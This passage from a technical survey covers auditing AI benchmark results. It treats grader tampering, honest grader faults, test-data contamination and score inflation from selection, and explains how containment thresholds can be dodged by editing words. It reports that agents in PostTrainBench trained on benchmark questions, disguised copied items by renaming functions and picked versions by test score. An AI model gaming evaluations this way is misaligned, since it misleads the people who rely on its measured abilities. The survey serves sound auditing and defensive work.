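The agent may also write the result itself. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the evaluation software takes the grade from the grader's own output and never from a file the agent could have modified. It also checks the grader's digest against the released version and flags possible signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a results file that existed before grading began. A flag is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove tampering.

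### Honest faults that look like tampering

An oracle can change, or disagree with a corrected score, even when no agent has interfered with it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, without running any agents. Liu found four faults, none caused by cheating.

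HAL compared its own general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for τ-bench's airline tasks. Across nine models, Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. But τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending it. As a result, τ-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

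Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own scoring rule to the ungraded runs. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, tying it with Tool-Calling. Not all of this increase shows skill, because most of it came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database, and any agent that leaves the database unchanged passes those tasks. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 of the newly passing runs contained the required change.

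No digest would have revealed this fault, because nobody had altered the grader. An ordinary clean copy would also have missed it, because a copy that waits for the same formal ending skips the same runs. A clean copy can show that somebody changed the oracle after the freeze, but it reproduces any earlier mistake. A preflight that tests the oracle's invariants may catch some of these mistakes, but it also needs to try every scaffold's way of ending a run.

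A fault in τ²-bench would have looked much more like tampering. Its developers provide a command for scoring saved runs with newer grading code. For four files of telecom tasks, the command misidentified the type of run and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command warned about individual tool calls but reported no error and printed the new scores as usual. An auditor comparing the old and new graders would have found a changed digest and a large drop in scores, both caused by a software release. A correct update can also change the order of a leaderboard. When τ²-bench's developers announced and published repairs to their banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

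The other two faults were in HAL's records. Its cost column counted some model calls twice, doubling the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. By Liu's count, 68% of the airline records in HAL's archive listed the grader's actions as the agent's, the problem that Chen described. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL faults and published warnings within about five weeks of Liu's report, but they left the published numbers unchanged.

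An auditor can often separate an honest fault from tampering by scoring something that no agent has touched. If the lender's reference classifier also gets different scores from the workspace and the clean copy, the cause is probably in the set-up. In 11 of Atinafu and Cohen's 240 unprotected benign episodes, the scores differed although the agent had done nothing.

At that rate, a mismatch alone is weak evidence. Suppose that 2% of runs involve tampering that leaves every listed digest unchanged, and that all of these produce a mismatch. Then 1,000 runs would include 20 mismatches from tampering and about 45 from the other 980 runs, so only 31% of the mismatches would come from tampering. A difference of 13 points is stronger evidence than a difference of 0.2, because it is harder to attribute to chance.

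Liu's main remedy is to publish more about the grader. A note beside the score of 0.30 saying that the grader had examined only 51% of the runs would have warned readers not to compare the two scaffolds. Each score should also be published with the version of the grader that produced it, and a leaderboard that re-grades old runs should list the tasks whose results changed. The records should label every action as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the grader. These measures take little effort and would be equally useful for investigating tampering and honest mistakes.

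### Testing the checks on corrupted records

The checks can be faulty, and a series of clean results does not show whether they work. *EnvOS* tested its checks by deliberately corrupting saved records of real runs. One kind of test changed the timing so that the appointment appeared to move before the agent had seen the original details. A check that looked only at the final booking might miss this change. The tests also included controls, valid records that the checks should accept.

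They repeated the exercise with test cases from three sources. A separate AI model with access to the project's files built 28 cases, and the AI agents that had built the checks did not see them. The program that scores outcomes gave the expected verdict on all 28 cases. The program that decides whether a run is valid did so on 24, and a replay of the original evaluator did so on only 10.

For the next set, a model wrote specifications after seeing only excerpts from the rules and a description of the record format. The developers turned these into test cases and admitted 36 of them, 10 controls and 26 corrupted records. The checks accepted all the controls, caught 24 of the corrupted records and gave no verdict on the other two. The outcome program alone would have accepted 10 of the corrupted records as clean, which is a good reason to check more than the final result.

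The last set was the most independent, because another company's AI agent designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The checks caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean, and rejected 3 of 16 controls. Simpler checks of the raw logs caught only 4 of the 39. EnvOS's developers dispute the expected verdict in 19 cases but kept the original results in their headline figures.

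The share of corrupted records that passed as clean was therefore zero in one set and 31% in another. The sets contained different corruptions and the disputes are unresolved, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the checks would fail in practice. Still, the difference suggests that people who test a detector on faults they chose or built themselves will probably overrate it. The lender could ask a colleague who has not seen its checks to alter some copies of a finished run, perhaps by changing a few outcomes, swapping a library or adding a configuration file, and to leave others untouched.

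Testing of this kind can also cast doubt on old scores. EnvOS's developers found 11 defects in their system through various checks. Seven of the defects were in code that had already produced a verdict on a model.

### Sealing the answers

A manifest kept by the evaluator does not protect against an evaluator who changes the answers. For instance, the lender could correct some outcomes after seeing which model had won. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) outline a remedy, a "sealed manifest", as part of a proposed common format for checking agents built with different software. They have not yet built or tested the sealed manifest, which would contain the expected outputs only as commitments that the agent's developers could not read but the evaluation software could verify.

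A commitment is usually a digest of the answer combined with a long random number. The lender could combine its file of 2,000 outcomes with such a number, publish the digest before the run and keep the file and the number secret. After scoring, it would give both to an auditor, who would recompute the digest. A match would show that the lender had settled on these outcomes before the run.

Sealing each answer separately would let software check one prediction at a time, but it would still have to protect the random numbers. Because a loan has only two possible outcomes, anyone who obtained its random number could try "default", compare the digest and know the answer. Recovering all 2,000 outcomes would take at most 2,000 attempts. Sealed answers also require an exact match, so "0.5" and "0.50" would have different digests, and the method does not suit tasks with many correct solutions.

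Sealing would make it harder to read the answers in the manifest or to change them unnoticed. Wattamwar and colleagues expect it to make contamination detectable, which seems too optimistic, because a developer who found the answers elsewhere would leave every commitment intact. They also plan to record digests of the manifest, the agent's version and the model's name, and to digitally sign the reports, which anyone who handles them can currently edit. A signature would show that nobody had changed a report since its author signed it, but the score in it could still have come from a faulty or altered oracle.

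## Detecting test data in an agent's training set

Even a clean-copy score is misleading if the agent trained its classifier on the test outcomes. When the agent's task is to train a model or assemble its training data, the auditor can usually search the training set for test data.

Test data can influence the result in five ways, and a search for copied text covers only two of them.

| What happens | In the loan example | Where to look |
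|---|---|---|
| Copied test items | The agent adds the 2,000 test loans to the training file | Matching hashes in the two files |
| Near-copies | It rounds the incomes before adding the loans | Partial overlap between records |
| A model already trained on the test labels | It downloads a default predictor that somebody else fitted to the same public records | Download log; the model's documentation |
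| Preprocessing fitted on test data | It replaces each postcode with the default rate there, calculated from all 10,000 loans | The agent's code |
| Choosing among versions by test score | It scores 20 versions on the test file and submits the best | The number of times it ran the test |

The postcode column is probably the easiest of these to miss. If only one of the 10,000 loans comes from a certain postcode, and it is a test loan, the "default rate" for that postcode is that loan's outcome, 0 or 1. The classifier can then get the answer from what looks like ordinary background information. No test loan appears among the training rows, so comparing the two files would find nothing. The auditor has to read the code, or recalculate the column from the training loans alone and see how far the accuracy falls. Other preprocessing mistakes matter much less. For example, calculating the average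 income from 10,000 loans instead of 6,000 would hardly change the classifier.

These problems are older than AI agents. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. Their eight types of leakage include duplicated records and preprocessing the training and test data together. When they corrected these kinds of errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models no longer did substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Most of these errors were presumably honest, so a leak in an agent's code is not in itself evidence that the agent was looking for a shortcut.

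### Exact matches and n-gram containment

To find exact copies, an auditor converts every test item and training example to a standard form, for instance by lowercasing the text and removing punctuation and extra spaces, and then compares their hashes. This is fast even for millions of examples, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed.

Near-copies require a measure of partial overlap. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. If *G*(*x*) is the set of n-grams in test item *x*, and *G*(*T*) is the set of n-grams in the training set, then

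containment(*x*) = |*G*(*x*) ∩ *G*(*T*)| / |*G*(*x*)|.

Containment is the share of a test item's n-grams that also occur in the training set. A 48-word item has 48 − 8 + 1 = 41 eight-word sequences. If an agent copies the item into its training data but changes one word near the middle, the eight sequences that include that word no longer match. The other 33 do, so the containment is 33/41, or 0.80, and an audit with a threshold of 0.8 flags the item. Changing a second word, well away from the first, removes another eight matches and lowers the containment to 25/41, or 0.61. The item is then not flagged, although 46 of its 48 words are the same. Changing every eighth word, six in all, would reduce the containment to zero.

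A reader would recognise the same question in both texts. Low containment therefore rules out long stretches of copied text, but not a paraphrase or translation, which could teach the model the answer.

A lower threshold helps a little. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, samples about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them. This would probably catch the copy with two changed words, but not one with three, whose containment is 0.41 (17/41). The developers acknowledge that no such filter can rule out all leakage.

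Shorter sequences also make the measure less sensitive to edits, but they produce more false alarms. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compares the training data of a safety model with two agent benchmarks, using sequences of 1 to 13 words. The short sequences overlap noticeably because they consist largely of common English words. At ten words the overlap is zero, which the paper describes as no evidence of verbatim leakage, the strongest conclusion the measure can support.

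The same calculation works for material that an agent can look up. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 medical test cases with 8,178 texts available to its agent. Containment averaged 0.1% per case and was never higher than 1.5%. The texts are therefore very unlikely to include a copied case, though a text might still give the diagnosis in other words.

To catch paraphrases, an auditor can have a language model read the most suspicious pairs of training examples and test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks. A judging model decided whether each shortlisted training example was a copy or paraphrase of a test question, revealed its answer or method, or merely resembled it in style. The developers removed 20,671 examples that the judge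 considered severely contaminated. These made up about 0.09% of the training data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, so a contamination rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor says whether it is a share of the training data or of the benchmark questions.

### Thresholds in Curation-Bench

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, leave this unclear in their audit. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, gives an agent a large pool of examples to select from or rewrite as training data for another model. In the main experiment, the agent chooses 10,000 of about 665,000 examples, and the benchmark's software trains a model on them to answer questions about images. The agent sees the model's scores on eight benchmarks and tries again.

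The audit joins each question in the agent's selection to its answer, standardizes the text and compares it with the test questions and answers. It uses SHA-256 hashes to find exact matches and counts text as a near-copy if the eight-word overlap is at least 0.8. It then calculates two rates for each benchmark.

| Status | Exact-match rate | Near-copy rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Below 5% | and below 10% | The agent can proceed |
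| Warning | At least 5% | or at least 10% | The agent sees the overlap and can proceed |
| High risk | At least 10% | or at least 20% | The agent must change its selection and repeat the audit |

Kang and colleagues call the rates "per-benchmark" but do not say whether the denominator is the number of questions in the benchmark or in the agent's selection. If it is the number in the benchmark, an agent could include 19 exact copies from a 400-question benchmark without a warning and 39 without being stopped. If it is the number in the selection, an agent that selected 10,000 questions could include all 400, because they would make up only 4% of the total. Since each benchmark has its own rate, the agent could also include seven more benchmarks of that size and still get a clean result.

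Even the stricter reading is too lenient for the differences the benchmark is meant to measure. The best agent working without special guidance achieved an average score of 33.7. Suppose it had copied just under 5% of the questions in every benchmark, and the model had learned all the copied answers. The score would have risen by about 0.05 × (100 − 33.7), or 3.3 points, without a warning. The agent's actual lead over the strongest published method in the comparison was 0.4 points. (This is a weakness in the rule, not evidence that any of the agents cheated.)

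It is reasonable to tolerate some matches, because two datasets may both ask whether there is a dog in the picture and answer "yes" about different pictures. The audit as described compares only text, so it would count this as an exact match. It would also miss a test picture paired with a reworded question, so someone trying to cheat could stay well below the thresholds by changing a few words in each question. A better audit would also compare the pictures, and would have someone read the matches instead of allowing a fixed percentage of them.

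It is also unclear whether the audit is mandatory. The main text requires every selection to pass it before training, but the appendix says the agent "may" run it and lists only format and size as conditions for submission.

### The best of twenty equal versions

An agent can also raise its measured score by keeping whichever version does best on the test, as the agent that wrote 100 versions of the loan classifier did. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions on 500 test items, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of one measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.79 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the versions' errors are independent, the top-scoring version will on average score about 1.87 × 1.79 = 3.3 points too high, or 83.3%.

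If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the effect is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 1.7 points. Even with only five independent versions, the best would still score about 2.1 points too high.

In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues trained the same model on ten random selections of data. The average score was 31.9 and the best was 32.5, so choosing the best run added 0.6 points by chance alone. The benchmark's main result for an agent is also its best score in a session, usually of ten attempts. Kang and colleagues sensibly compare this with the best random run as well as the average. But they give only one score for each published method, so selection alone might account for the best agent's 0.4-point lead.

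The standard way to avoid selecting a model on test data is to choose the version on validation data and use the test data once. If the agent has already used the test data to choose, the auditor can count the test evaluations in the log and score the chosen version on new items. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of systems that automate scientific research, tests for this kind of selection separately from data leakage. Separate tests make sense because checking the training set for test data doesn't show how the agent chose the final model.

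### Agents that trained on the benchmark

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small base model to do well on a benchmark. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions reliably. The rules prohibited training on the test data, changing the evaluation script and starting from any other model. The agents had unrestricted internet access, and the benchmarks were public.

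A second agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, inspected the code from each run for forbidden data or models. If it found either, the run received the base model's score. In an extended evaluation, it flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Rank and colleagues sort the contamination methods into four groups, some of which would be easier than others to detect with the text comparisons described above.

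| What agents did | Would comparing text reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Loaded the benchmark and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, ten times | Yes, even by exact match |
| Put test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. Claude Opus 4.6 renamed functions but left the rest of the code the same | Probably, by n-gram containment |
| Wrote new examples to suit the test. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model had failed; Kimi K2.5 used the marking criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Probably not |
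| Trained on a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval, a programming benchmark | Only if the problems were close copies and the auditor checked the downloaded data |

The public copy of BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions, has a subset misleadingly named "train" that contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on this subset without detecting that it was test data. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it may have been accidental. The result is invalid either way. An auditor should compare a dataset's contents with the test data rather than rely on the dataset's name.

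Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Eight of the flags were on HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times (three times with each of four base models). If each flag came from a different run, two-thirds of its HumanEval runs were contaminated, compared with one in seven of its runs overall.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which scored much lower, had only a third as many runs as Claude Opus 4.6, so the raw flag counts are not comparable.

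The judge's verdicts are also uncertain, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge. Its instructions allow an agent to view test questions if it does not train on them, so it is debatable whether an agent that writes new examples to suit the test has broken the rules. The instructions also list unclear cases as forbidden, yet require the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against it are stronger, so two careful judges could disagree about the same code. A log of the files that the training program opened, like the one in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, would settle some of these cases but not those in which the agent rewrote the questions.

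PostTrainBench also allowed agents to select models by test score. As Prasad and colleagues point out, the agents received an evaluation script that scores a model on the benchmark's own test set. They could run it as often as they liked, and some wrote up to ten versions of their training script. Selection could inflate scores substantially on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. If five versions each had a true accuracy of 5% and independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 10% on average. Retesting it on the same questions would remove luck from randomness in its answers, but not luck from questions that happened to suit it.

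### Models that already contain the labels

Comparing datasets cannot reveal that an agent has downloaded a model that somebody else trained on the test labels, because the labels have shaped the model's weights and the files may contain no test items. The auditor has to find out where the model came from. Even the base model that an evaluator supplies may be contaminated, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and their answers.

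*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) presents BOTTLED, a benchmark in which an agent must label millions of items on a budget far too small for a large language model to read each one, so it might train a small model or write a program instead. The three datasets are public, labels included, so an agent could also download the answers. To look for such downloads, the researchers used a proxy server that recorded the agents' web requests and blocked pages known to offer the labels or models trained on them.

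Because the list of blocked pages might be incomplete, a judging agent then examined all 60 runs. The judge had the agent's instructions, files, reasoning and commands, the log of web requests, and the correct labels. It was told to trace any download missing from the workspace, in case the agent had moved or deleted it. It could judge a run clean, contaminated or in need of human review.

The judge found 59 clean runs and one contaminated run, and sent none for human review. The contaminated run was on RAID, a dataset for detecting text written by AI. The main site for downloading models was blocked, so the agent used a mirror site to get a detector trained partly on RAID. The run scored 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A clean run by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.925, so an auditor who investigated only surprisingly good results could have missed the contaminated run. Sonthalia and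 colleagues blocked more pages, repeated the run and used the new result.

"Clean" here includes runs in which the agent tried and failed to get the labels, and runs in which it got them but the judge was certain that they did not affect the answers. The 59 verdicts are therefore claims that the scores did not depend on the labels, which the agent may still have seen.

Sonthalia and colleagues describe no test of the judge on runs with known contamination. The one case it caught was easy, because the agent named the detector and its training data in its final report. If the judge catches only half of such cases, this single catch would suggest that it missed about one more among the 59. Planting a few disguised downloads would give a better estimate.

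### An uneven jump in ABot-ER's scores

Sometimes an unusual score prompts the audit. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a model that helps robots interpret scenes and plan actions. In each round of development, an AI agent studies the model's mistakes and proposes changes to the training data, and the developers retrain the model. In the third round, the model scored 100 on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator. Its scores on two other planning benchmarks showed no comparable change. A real improvement in planning should have raised all three scores, so the developers investigated.

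They found two unrelated faults. The software had written its summary after only 12 of the 300 test episodes had finished, all successfully, and a later stage reused that summary. Recalculated over all 300 episodes, the score was 27. At that success rate, the chance of 12 random episodes all succeeding is less than one in a million, so the first 12 cannot have been typical, perhaps because the easiest episodes finished first.

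The second fault was real contamination. An old collection of planning data contained official test trajectories, step-by-step records of the tasks in the benchmark, and the model had trained on them. The developers therefore rejected the corrected score of 27 as well. They removed all 23,565 records from three data sources and restarted training from the original pretrained model. Deleting the records would not have removed what the model had already learned from them.

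The developers found the leak by investigating the uneven jump, but the leak had not caused the jump. If the summary had been correct, a score of 27 would probably not have raised suspicion. Two later models, trained after the clean-up, scored 25 and 30. Their training differed in other ways too, but there is little sign that the leaked trajectories had helped much. Comparing related benchmarks is an easy way to choose what to investigate, but it can miss a leak that has little effect or one that raises all the related scores together.

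In the second round, the developers had removed 1,524 records that overlapped with test data, but this did not prevent the problem. In their final audit, they looked for copied images and videos using perceptual hashes, which, unlike cryptographic hashes, stay similar when two images look alike. The index of these hashes covered only 57.72% of the 707,758 media files. The developers found no overlap with the test media among the indexed files and list the rest as a residual risk.

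Removing copied data also does not remove the effects of selection. The agent that proposes new training data reads the model's answers to individual test items, although it may not use the items as source material. The developers also choose which saved version of the model to keep partly by counting the benchmarks on which it beats other public models, and they report the final results on the same 12 benchmarks. On one of these, saved versions from the same training run differed by two to three points. To measure how much this selection contributed to the final score, the developers would need a benchmark that was not used to train or choose the model.

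## Detecting answers the model already remembers

The lender can search the training file its agent assembled, but not the data used to train the agent's language model, because most developers do not publish that data. An outside auditor has to look instead for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on test data.

Public test items reach training data because developers collect text and code from the web in bulk. Some of this material comes from the benchmark's own files, but a model can also learn the answer to a software task from later versions of the project's code. For example, later copies of the projects in SWE-bench Verified usually contain the fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still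 in the projects. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data would therefore leave many of the answers in.

There are several tests for remembered items, and all of them can give false alarms.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an item | The item's text and the model's output | The ending is easy to predict |
| Planted marker | A marker in the benchmark's files from the start | The model saw the marker somewhere else |
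| Date split | Dated items and the model's training cutoff | The newer items are harder |
| Rewording | New versions that are equally difficult | The new versions are harder, or lack legitimate clues |
| Ordering | A dataset in an arbitrary published order, and the model's probabilities for any text | The order was not arbitrary |

### Completing an item from its beginning

To test for verbatim memory, the auditor gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it produces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. The model completed almost no problems published after its training.

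Lower rates are harder to interpret. Anand tried the test on seven open models, using problems from AIME 2026, a competition held after all seven had been trained, so they could not have memorised the problems. The models completed none exactly when given 40% or 60% of a problem, but completed 6.2% exactly when given 80%. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be the only part left to complete.

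Short endings also distorted the results on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely matched the true ending on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words hidden, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 hidden. Anand recommends hiding at least 15 words and showing no more than 60% of the item.

Another of Anand's remedies is to give the same items to models from other families, and to count a match only if those models mostly fail. This cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. However, if every family trained on the same famous problem, the comparison will make the problem look merely predictable.

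A model that can finish the question may still not know the answer, so a match is evidence of exposure but not of dependence.

### Planted markers

A canary is a unique string that a benchmark's authors put in its files. *BetterBench* (2024) explains that developers can search for the string and drop any files that contain it before training, and that benchmark authors can later check whether a model has learned it. The string should contain enough random characters that a model could not guess it.

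*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary. Its detector also looks for near matches, since a model might change or omit a character. However, 22 of the characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed only those 22 would match 79% of the string, so the threshold for a near match has to be well above 79%.

AgentFairBench puts the same canary in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the canary and the model's developer never had access to the repository, AgentFairBench concludes that the unpublished set must have leaked. But the repository is public, so it would be hard to establish that none of its text reached the model. Using a different canary for each set would avoid the problem.

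A model that reproduces a canary string has seen it, but perhaps only on a web page that discusses the benchmark without including any test items. Failure to reproduce the canary is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test items, because people who copy them to other sites may leave the canary out, and a developer who wants to train on them can delete it. Encrypting the test files gives better protection against accidental collection. Ordinary compression is not enough, according to BetterBench, because some web crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

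### Items from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. Suppose a model solves 62% of the tasks published before its cutoff and 48% of those published after it. Memory might explain the 14-point drop, but the newer tasks may also be harder. An older model whose cutoff precedes both sets can help separate these explanations. If its success rate falls from 40% to 30%, difficulty probably accounts for about 10 of the 14 points.

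Even an item published after the cutoff may not be new. Anand notes that the evaluation project MathArena found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with at most 53% for tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark. Models also did worse on newer bug reports from the benchmark's own projects. This suggests that they remembered particular tasks, but some models may have seen some of the newer reports too. Most of those reports date from after the benchmark's tasks were collected, and collection ended before some of the models' training cutoffs.

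BenchChecker, a system by Wu and colleagues, first tests whether a model trained on a project. It shows the model the beginnings of code snippets that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to predict, and counts how often the model supplies the missing part. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time, its chance of at least 6 successes in 20 independent attempts would be about 1%. BenchChecker then checks whether the project's code already contained the fix at the model's training cutoff. If it did, and the first test suggests the model trained on the project, the model probably trained on the fix too.

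On three open models with known training data, BenchChecker scored about 0.9 at separating contaminated tasks from clean ones (guessing would score 0.5). When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks it flagged from SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, the success rates of the top ten submissions on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. This drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Some of it may not come from memorization, because the remaining tasks include many whose original fix did not last, and these may be harder.

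### Rewording the item or disguising the project

If a model depends on remembered wording, its score should fall when an auditor rewrites the test items without changing their difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes this kind of comparison for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of the card, the model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on new versions. Every model tested did slightly better on the new versions, so those versions may be a little easier, which could hide a small effect of memory.

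In software tasks, a model may still recognise the code after the bug report is reworded. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified as well. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug, without changing its behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the tasks with either the original or reworded bug reports. Renaming alone reduced this to 40.4%, and all the changes together to 35.6%. Across four models, the full disguise lowered the solve rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, although the model with the largest drop attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

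Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27%, or 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with so few solved tasks, a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

Contamination also may not explain all of the lost points. A model that knows where the web framework Django keeps its database code will find a bug there more quickly, as an experienced Django programmer would. That knowledge would also help with a new bug, so using it is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to predict performance on well-known projects, but remembering the fix for this particular bug is not. The disguise makes both kinds of memory less useful, so we can't tell from the drop in the score how much is due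 to each.

### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control the rate of false alarms. Many datasets have an arbitrary order, so a model should show no systematic preference for the published order unless it has seen the dataset. Training on the published file may have taught it which item follows which.

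A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The auditor joins the test items together in their published order, asks the model for the probability of the whole text, and then does the same for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles are more likely than the published order, the p-value is

p = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is as likely as the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. An uncontaminated model would rank the published order first among the 100 only about 1% of the time. (This does not mean that the model is 99% likely to be contaminated, which also depends on how plausible contamination was beforehand.)

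With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01, and getting it much lower takes a lot of computing. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the dataset into blocks and shuffled the items within each one. They tested whether the model assigned a higher likelihood to the published order than to the shuffled orders, on average across the blocks.

They tried both versions on a model they had trained themselves, with ten test sets planted in its training data. The tests detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, but none of the three that appeared once. Further experiments put the threshold for detection at about four copies. On public models such as LLaMA2 and GPT-2 XL, they found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. But they reported 38 p-values, and 38 independent tests would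 have about a 4% chance of producing at least one value that low by luck.

The ordering test is now mainly of historical interest for auditing leading models. The title calls it "black box" because the auditor does not need the training data or the model's weights. But the auditor does need the model's log probabilities for text the auditor chooses, and most closed models return only the text they generate. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) makes the same objection to tests based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The ordering test would also miss a model that learned the fixes from the software projects themselves, where the benchmark's order does not appear.

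### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the audit that followed. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judging model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the answer and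 might give it away, another judge checked the strong cases for excessive hints. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks.

- **GPT-5.2** received part of a bug report about an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. It gave the exact condition that the official fix adds, including a check for a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned.
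- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identifier and produced the corrected username rule, along with details of the task description.

OpenAI concluded that all the models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, and that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The examples are good evidence of exposure, but they do not show how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered or how many points that added to its score. They also cannot show whether a model learned a fix from the benchmark or from Django's own code.

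The same post also reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the rate among tasks that o3 solved easily is probably lower. Such faults lower scores, but a model that remembers a requirement missing from the task description can pass a test that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail.

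### SWE-bench Pro and its public copies

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI probed models on it and found much rarer and milder signs of memorization. No model produced a complete official fix word for word.

*AgentSeal*, an audit tool, looks for public copies of benchmark answers without testing any model. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from open-source projects. People copy code into other repositories, course projects and datasets whatever its licence, which weakens the argument that the benchmark resists contamination because restrictive licences discourage companies from training on the projects' code. AgentSeal found the following among the 731 public tasks.

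| Finding | Tasks | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Content that overlaps with an index of public code | 12 | The text is in a collection resembling training data |
| Text of the official fix in other public repositories, date unknown | 234 (32%) | The answer is available somewhere else |
| Hidden test code visible in the project's public record of the change | 148 (20%) | Anyone can read those tests |

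None of these figures is a contamination rate. Some of the 234 copies may have appeared after a given model's training cutoff, and older ones may not be in its training data. AgentSeal's developers say the survey does not show that any model trained on a task or memorised one. The copies still matter because an agent with internet access might find them during a run.

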